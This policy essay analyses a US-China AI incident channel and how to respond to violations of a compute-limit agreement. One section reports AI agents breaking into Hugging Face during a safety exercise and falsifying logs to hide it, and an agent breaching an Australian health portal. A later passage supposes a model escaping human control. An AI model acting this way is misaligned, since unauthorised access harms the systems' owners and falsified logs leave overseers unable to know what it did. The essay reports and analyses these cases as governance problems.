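MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls out of the dialogue. That makes sense while the two countries are only exchanging information about testing, because neither has to give anything up and so neither needs a reward. But an agreement to limit compute would require China, which is behind, to give up its chance to catch up, and China would probably ask for better access to chips in return.

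### Harm that no government ordered

The incident channel could become useful well before any such agreement, because AI systems have already broken into computers without any government telling them to. VOA, the American state broadcaster, describes two cases from 2026. In the first, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done. In the second, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

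Falsified logs can keep even the company that runs the agents from knowing what they have done. The company's government would then be unable to warn another country or answer an accusation.

Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have much more reason to if an American agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, especially during a crisis. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that either country could easily mistake an AI cyber incident for intentional escalation. It wants the two countries to keep communicating about AI safety while they compete in other areas.

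The law also distinguishes accidents from attacks. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is normally responsible for a company's act only if it directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the act as its own. The state may still be at fault if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. If China took countermeasures against the United States for an accident at an American company, China could itself be violating international law.

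But a government that had ordered an attack could also claim that an out-of-control AI system had carried it out. China would have little reason to believe an American denial without evidence, such as the system's logs. The developer alone would have most of this evidence, and would need a way to pass it on.

For this reason the channel would have to stay open while the governments argued over blame. If China closed it in protest, Chinese engineers might lose their quickest way to learn which systems the agent had entered and how to shut it out, and Washington would lose its best chance to show that the attack was an accident. China could keep the channel open and still protest, demand compensation or restrict the company's business.

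One precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. It remained in force through the wars in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, partly because both countries wanted these warnings for their own safety. An AI channel would offer a similar benefit, but governments may have to use it far more often, and each notice could embarrass a company and reveal weaknesses in its security. The two governments could make reporting easier by agreeing that a notice is not an admission of responsibility.

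### When one side should tell the other

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what information each side would give the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. The table applies these thresholds, and an American proposal reported by Stan, to a breach like the one in Australia.

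| Who | What would call for a notice | Would a similar breach in China qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | An agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Yes |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Only if it caused such harm |
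| Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or a deliberate attack using AI | Yes, if it happened during research |
| US government, before the September summit | An incident that counts as a threat to national security | Unclear |

Chan's threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies and spare companies from reporting every mistake to a rival government. But officials on each side might then use the channel for the first time during a crisis. Investigators also need time to establish how much harm an agent has done, especially if it has falsified logs, and by then the other government may have reached its own conclusions.

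Triolo's threshold would give the two sides more practice, much as daily notifications under New START did for Washington and Moscow, but it would probably also produce many trivial notices. The governments could combine the two thresholds by having technical staff exchange brief notices about any unauthorised access and involving senior officials only when an incident caused serious harm. Sisson wants the two countries' leaders to be told quickly about the most dangerous cases, such as those affecting nuclear command systems.

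A low threshold, however, requires each side to reveal more. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A first notice could give only the time of the incident, the systems affected and the steps needed to stop the agent, leaving out how the developer built the model. Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, since neither government can warn the other about an accident it doesn't know about.

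## Three violations of a compute limit, and the responses compared

The United States and China have not promised each other any limits in their AI talks. Suppose they signed an agreement that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and required each country to declare its AI chips. The three violations that follow are also hypothetical.

### How quickly a violator could finish

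If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, which is 40 per cent of its top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup>, a single chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach the limit. A run at the limit therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, whether the developer uses many chips briefly or a few for years.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Complete runs possible in 5 days | Complete runs possible in 90 days |
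|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | None | None |
| 1,000 | 29 days | None | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1 | 31 |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 8 | 155 |

The MIRI draft gives an accused country five days to answer an inquiry. A violator with 1,000 chips would still be in the middle of its run by then, but one with 10,000 chips would have finished.

Penalties outside the agreement take longer. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power gives existing providers ninety days to get licences, and casts doubt on whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. After that deadline, sanctions usually take more months to hurt.

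The low limit makes this less alarming. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows, so a model trained just above the limit would not be very powerful by today's standards. A run a hundred times larger would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or 58 days on 50,000. Inspectors would have weeks or months to notice it if they knew about the site.

If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, this hundredfold margin will disappear in a little over four years unless the parties lower the limit. At that rate, five chips would matter as much next year as sixteen do now, and Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

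### Why nobody can take back a finished model

Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). If the Soviet Union had built a surplus missile, inspectors could have confirmed it was gone by watching workers cut it up.

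A finished AI model is a file. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and the inspectors would have no way to rule this out.

They could still limit what the violator did with the copy. A company needs many chips to serve millions of users, and inspectors could check what those chips were running. But Scher and colleagues warn that controlling how models are used would require more invasive measures than controlling training. Some uses also need very little hardware. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep outside a monitored facility under the MIRI draft, are enough to run DeepSeek-R1.

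A penalty after the training run may deter future violators, but it cannot remove what this violator gained from the run. To deny the violator that gain, the other side has to stop the run or secure the model before anyone copies it.

### Four possible responses

The injured government could choose an insulated response, keeping the agreement running and dealing with the violation through questions, inspections and temporary holds. It could suspend a matching right, denying the violator whatever the violator had denied it, as the United States did when it withheld New START data. It could also suspend the whole agreement, or impose penalties outside it, such as cutting off chips or trade.

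Ideally, a response would remove the violator's gain in time, keep inspectors at work, be easy to undo and do little harm if the finding was wrong.

### A late chip declaration

Suppose an American cloud company installs 2,000 H100s and declares them 45 days late. The chips could have done 90,000 chip-days of work in that time, enough for three forbidden runs. If the company had declared 100 chips 30 days late, those chips could have done only 3,000 chip-days, about a tenth of a run. Chip-days therefore measure the seriousness of a late declaration better than the number of chips or the length of the delay alone.

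China might discover the gap by comparing American declarations with the chip makers' production and sales records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that governments make the companies hand over these records.

In an insulated response, inspectors would first check whether anyone had switched the chips on. If the chips had spent the 45 days in crates, electricity records would show this and the dispute would be over. If they had been running, inspectors would need the company's job logs, which someone could have falsified. Inspectors could also count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think such physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access. The company could then leave the chips idle for 45 days to give up its head start, although this would not remove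 any model it had already trained.

China could instead withhold its own declarations for 45 days. It could easily reverse this step, but it would learn nothing about the 2,000 chips, and the United States could miss several training runs while it was unable to track new Chinese chips. If the company had made a clerical mistake, China's response would add a second gap to the records.

Suspending the whole agreement would send the inspectors home before they had found out how the chips had been used. It would probably also be unlawful, since a late declaration is not normally a material breach. Restricting mineral exports to the United States would leave the inspectors in place, but it would punish companies that had nothing to do with the error. It would also take months to have much effect, while inspectors might settle the problem in days.

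Repeated errors would be more worrying. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a plan for a US-China agreement in August 2026, report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented clusters Chinese developers can use for their most advanced models are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Even 1 per cent of that would be the equivalent of 12,000 H100s, which could reach the limit in about two and a half days if somebody connected them.

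### A run slightly above the limit

Now suppose a Chinese developer reports a run of 0.98 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but inspectors estimate 1.04 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Neither side has to be lying, because the developer may have left out a failed start that it had to repeat, or the two may disagree about whether generating training data counts.

The 4 per cent excess would bring little advantage. If algorithms keep improving at the usual rate of threefold a year, it would be equivalent to about 13 days of progress (ln 1.04 ÷ ln 3, in years). A run 10 per cent above the limit would be equivalent to about a month, and one at ten times the limit to about two years.

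| Response | Does it remove the gain in time? | Does inspection continue? | Can the parties undo it? | Harm if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer leaves the model unused in a monitored facility during a recount | Yes, if no copy has left | Yes | Yes | The developer loses a few weeks |
| The United States exceeds the limit by 4 per cent too | No, but the United States gets the same gain | Yes | No, because the American model would also exist | The United States commits the only violation |
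| The United States suspends the agreement | No | No | Only partly, because models trained in the meantime would remain | Both countries race because of a counting error |
| The United States cuts off the developer's supply of chips | No, because it takes months | Yes, unless China retaliates | Mostly, though lost customers may not return | The developer suffers for a legal run |

Holding the model is the best response, but it works only if inspectors were already at the site. The recount would also require access to the developer's records. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre, verified by both countries, that can run calculations without exposing private data. It could process the records and release only the total, but the governments would have to build it first.

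The recount would need experts too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that paid the usual inspectors' salaries might struggle to hire people who could win a technical argument with a developer.

### What a 6 per cent error means

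Research on verified compute disclosures gives some idea of how accurate such checks might become. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would have to check that a company used its visible compute as claimed and had no hidden compute.

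A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) gave a more detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant adversarial pressure. They published the proposal quickly, and in a blog version Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail.

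The proposal would cap the share of a company's compute spent on making AI more capable, rather than the size of a single run. The cap might be 15 per cent, for example. If the auditors could be wrong by 6 percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might really be spending 21 per cent. This weaker cap would still slow the company down.

The same error would be much too large for enforcing a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them within a 6 per cent error, and those chips could reach the limit in less than 12 hours.

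The 6 per cent is a measurement error, the distance between the auditors' figure and the true one, so it is not the probability of a false alarm either. That probability also depends on how close honest companies come to the cap and how much evidence the auditors require before accusing one. A company that cheats by hiding some of its compute adds to the measurement error, but this leads to a missed violation rather than a false alarm.

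For example, suppose the auditors' errors follow a bell curve and about 95 per cent of them are smaller than 6 percentage points. The cap is 15 per cent.

| Honest company's true share | Auditors accuse if they measure more than | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 14% | 15% | 37% |
| 14% | 21% | 1% |

The measurement error is the same in every row. The stricter standard in the last row prevents most false alarms, but a company that really used 20 per cent would escape accusation about 63 per cent of the time. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a company just under the cap that reports every two weeks has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in a year, if the errors are independent.

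The 6 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 7.9 per cent false-alarm rate at which the tied bargain failed in the earlier model. It is more useful as a reason for caution about small excesses. If inspectors could measure a single run to within 6 per cent, their estimate of 1.04 × 10<sup>24</sup> would be consistent with a true figure from 0.98 to 1.11 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the developer's own figure would be just inside that range.

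### A closed data centre

In the third case, satellite images and electricity data suggest a large training run at a Chinese site with room for 50,000 H100s. The United States asks to inspect the site, but China refuses, saying it is used for intelligence work.

That may be true. Daley writes that an inspector could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security. The United States would have the same reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out of some American sites. But the site could reach the limit in 14 hours, so during five days of argument it could complete a run more than eight times the limit.

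China could stop the clock by switching the site off, without letting anyone in. The United States could watch the site's heat and electricity use from outside. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes a related point about pausing all training. He writes that the tools for checking workloads are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites.

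Shutting one site for a few days would be fairly cheap. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost about $1.6 billion. If the chips last four years, five idle days would cost a little over $5 million, plus the value of the lost work. The United States could promise to cover these costs if inspectors found no violation.

| Response | Does it remove the gain in time? | Does inspection continue? | Can the parties undo it? | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
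|---|---|---|---|---|
| China shuts the site until the two sides agree on access | Yes, if it happens within hours | Yes, at other sites | Yes | A few million dollars and some delayed work |
| The United States closes a similar site to Chinese inspectors | No | Yes, but both sides see less | Yes | Both sides lose information for nothing |
| The United States suspends the agreement | No, and China can continue openly | No | Only partly, because new models would remain | A legitimate secret ends the limits |
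| The United States restricts chips or trade | Not within days | Yes, unless China retaliates | Partly | Months of losses on both sides |

China's reaction to a shutdown request would also be useful evidence. A government that is only protecting a secret can accept a shutdown more easily than one that wants to finish a forbidden run. If China refused both entry and a shutdown, the United States would have more reason to suspect a violation, but it still could not be certain, because Chinese forces might need the site every day.

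The case for outward linkage is strongest when China refuses both requests, because the insulated response would have failed and only a penalty outside the agreement would put any pressure on China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, so losing that access would hurt. But China would keep the other four-fifths, and if the United States began drafting the restriction only after the refusal, the suspected run would be over long before the restriction took effect. The two governments could penalize a refusal sooner by each paying a deposit when they sign, which either would forfeit as soon as it refused both requests.

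If either country revokes access, AI Frontiers suggests faster methods, including sabotage of key suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. A cyberattack might stop the run in time. But if the suspicion was wrong, the United States would have attacked Chinese intelligence systems, and Chinese leaders might see this as the start of a war.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

In 1938 Britain and the United States responded to Japan's larger battleships by allowing themselves to build larger ones too. This made sense because the danger was falling behind, and American battleships did not threaten Americans. If the United States feared only that a Chinese model would give China a military advantage, it could likewise train a model of the same size.

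But the danger may be that the model itself escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. In that case a second model increases the danger. Suppose each run above the limit has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The violation creates a 1 per cent risk, and a matching run raises it to about 2 per cent. The United States should match the run only if falling behind would be worse for it than an additional 1 per cent chance of disaster.

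The United States might not need to match a small Chinese violation, because its models are ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not closely follow American progress. China would find an American violation harder to ignore, because it would fall even further behind.

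A dangerous AI project is also harder to recognise than a weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only have to establish whether it is present. With AI, they may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a plan that would let the United States and China cripple each other's compute, argues that under nuclear deterrence, radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, whereas AI experts would probably disagree about whether a project had become dangerous.

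Progress in algorithms makes the limit ambiguous. At the usual rate of progress, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer questions, without new training.

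A country could therefore alarm its rival without breaking any rule. Punishing the country would be unfair and would discourage honest reporting, but ignoring the new model could be dangerous. The sensible response would be to renegotiate the limit, perhaps with a short voluntary pause on similar runs during the talks.

Suspending an AI agreement would also do more damage than suspending a missile treaty. Factories need months or years to build missiles, so the parties can usually return to a suspended treaty before much has changed. In a 30-day suspension, 10,000 chips could complete ten training runs at the old limit, and the models would still exist after the suspension ended.

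Lifland warns that if training runs are delayed but software research isn't slowed, unused improvements will accumulate in a "software overhang" that could cause a sudden jump when training resumes. After two years at the usual rate of software progress, the first unrestricted run would be as effective as one nine times larger at the start of the delay. The MIRI draft would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason, although checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips.

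### A graded schedule of responses

The critique of *AI 2040* says the plan has no procedure between leaders shouting at each other and their compute being destroyed. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could handle disagreements case by case, which would still be better than the present situation. But a violator with 50,000 chips could finish its run while governments were deciding what to do. Agreeing on the responses in advance, as in the example below, would be safer.

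| Level | Event | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chip declaration is wrong by less than 5,000 chip-days | The owner explains within five days and inspectors count the chips | The records are correct |
| 2 | The error is larger, inspectors suspect a forbidden run, or a run may have exceeded the limit, given the measurement error | Within hours, the owner stops the cluster and leaves any new model unused in a monitored facility | Inspectors reach a finding, or 30 days pass despite full cooperation |
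| 3 | A run clearly exceeded the limit | The developer cannot use the model, and cannot train above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for twice as long as the excess was worth | The period is over |
| 4 | A government refuses both entry and a shutdown for 24 hours | It forfeits its deposit and loses agreed supplies of chips or other goods, while inspections continue elsewhere | Inspectors get in |
| 5 | The refusal lasts 30 days, or inspectors find a hidden run at ten times the limit or more | The other government may suspend its own limits, but keeps inspections and the incident channel open as long as the violator does | Both governments agree on how to return to the limits |

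Level 1 stops at 5,000 chip-days because that is too little to complete a forbidden run. Even with H100s running at full speed on 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a run of that size would fall just short of the compute limit. An owner's errors over a year would be added together, so it could not pass off a large run as several small mistakes.

At level 3, a developer that exceeded the limit by 10 per cent would lose about two months of training, and one that reached three times the limit would lose two years. These penalties take away more than the violator gained, which Iklé thought necessary for deterrence, but they are imposed entirely within the agreement.

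The first two levels should begin automatically when records do not match. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend automatic triggers because governments have not demanded challenge inspections when a great power protected the violator. In an agreement between the United States and China, any suspect would itself be a great power. Level 4 would not need a vote either, because both governments would know whether either had refused entry and whether the site was still running. Levels 3 and 5 depend on a finding, so the schedule would fail if the accused could veto that finding, as might happen under the MIRI draft.

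### Two objections to the schedule

Advocates of linkage could object that the schedule lets a government know the exact penalty before it cheats. A government might decide that a powerful model was worth losing a deposit and some chip deliveries, finish its run during the 24 hours allowed at level 4, and then invite the inspectors in. With 50,000 chips, it could exceed the limit by about 70 per cent in that time.

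The parties could partly answer this objection by making the penalty grow with the number of chips at the site and the hours of delay, and by continuing it after inspectors enter until they have checked the logs. An excess of 70 per cent would also be worth only about six months of progress, so the agreement could survive it. If one hidden run could give a country permanent dominance, no fixed penalty would be large enough to deter it. Threatening to end the agreement would not work either, because the country would no longer need the agreement.

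Defenders of insulation could object that level 4 brings trade into what should be a technical dispute. A president who wanted new tariffs could demand entry to China's most sensitive site, knowing that China would refuse. China might respond to the tariffs by reducing inspectors' access to its other sites, as Iran reduced access after the United States restored sanctions, and the United States would know less than before.

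The shutdown option gives some protection against this, because China could use it to avoid the penalty without revealing anything. A yearly limit on inspection requests, and compensation whenever inspectors found nothing, would discourage false accusations. A president determined to impose tariffs could still do so, as he can without an AI agreement. But the schedule would at least require him to request an inspection first, and to lift the level 4 penalty once China had let inspectors check the logs.
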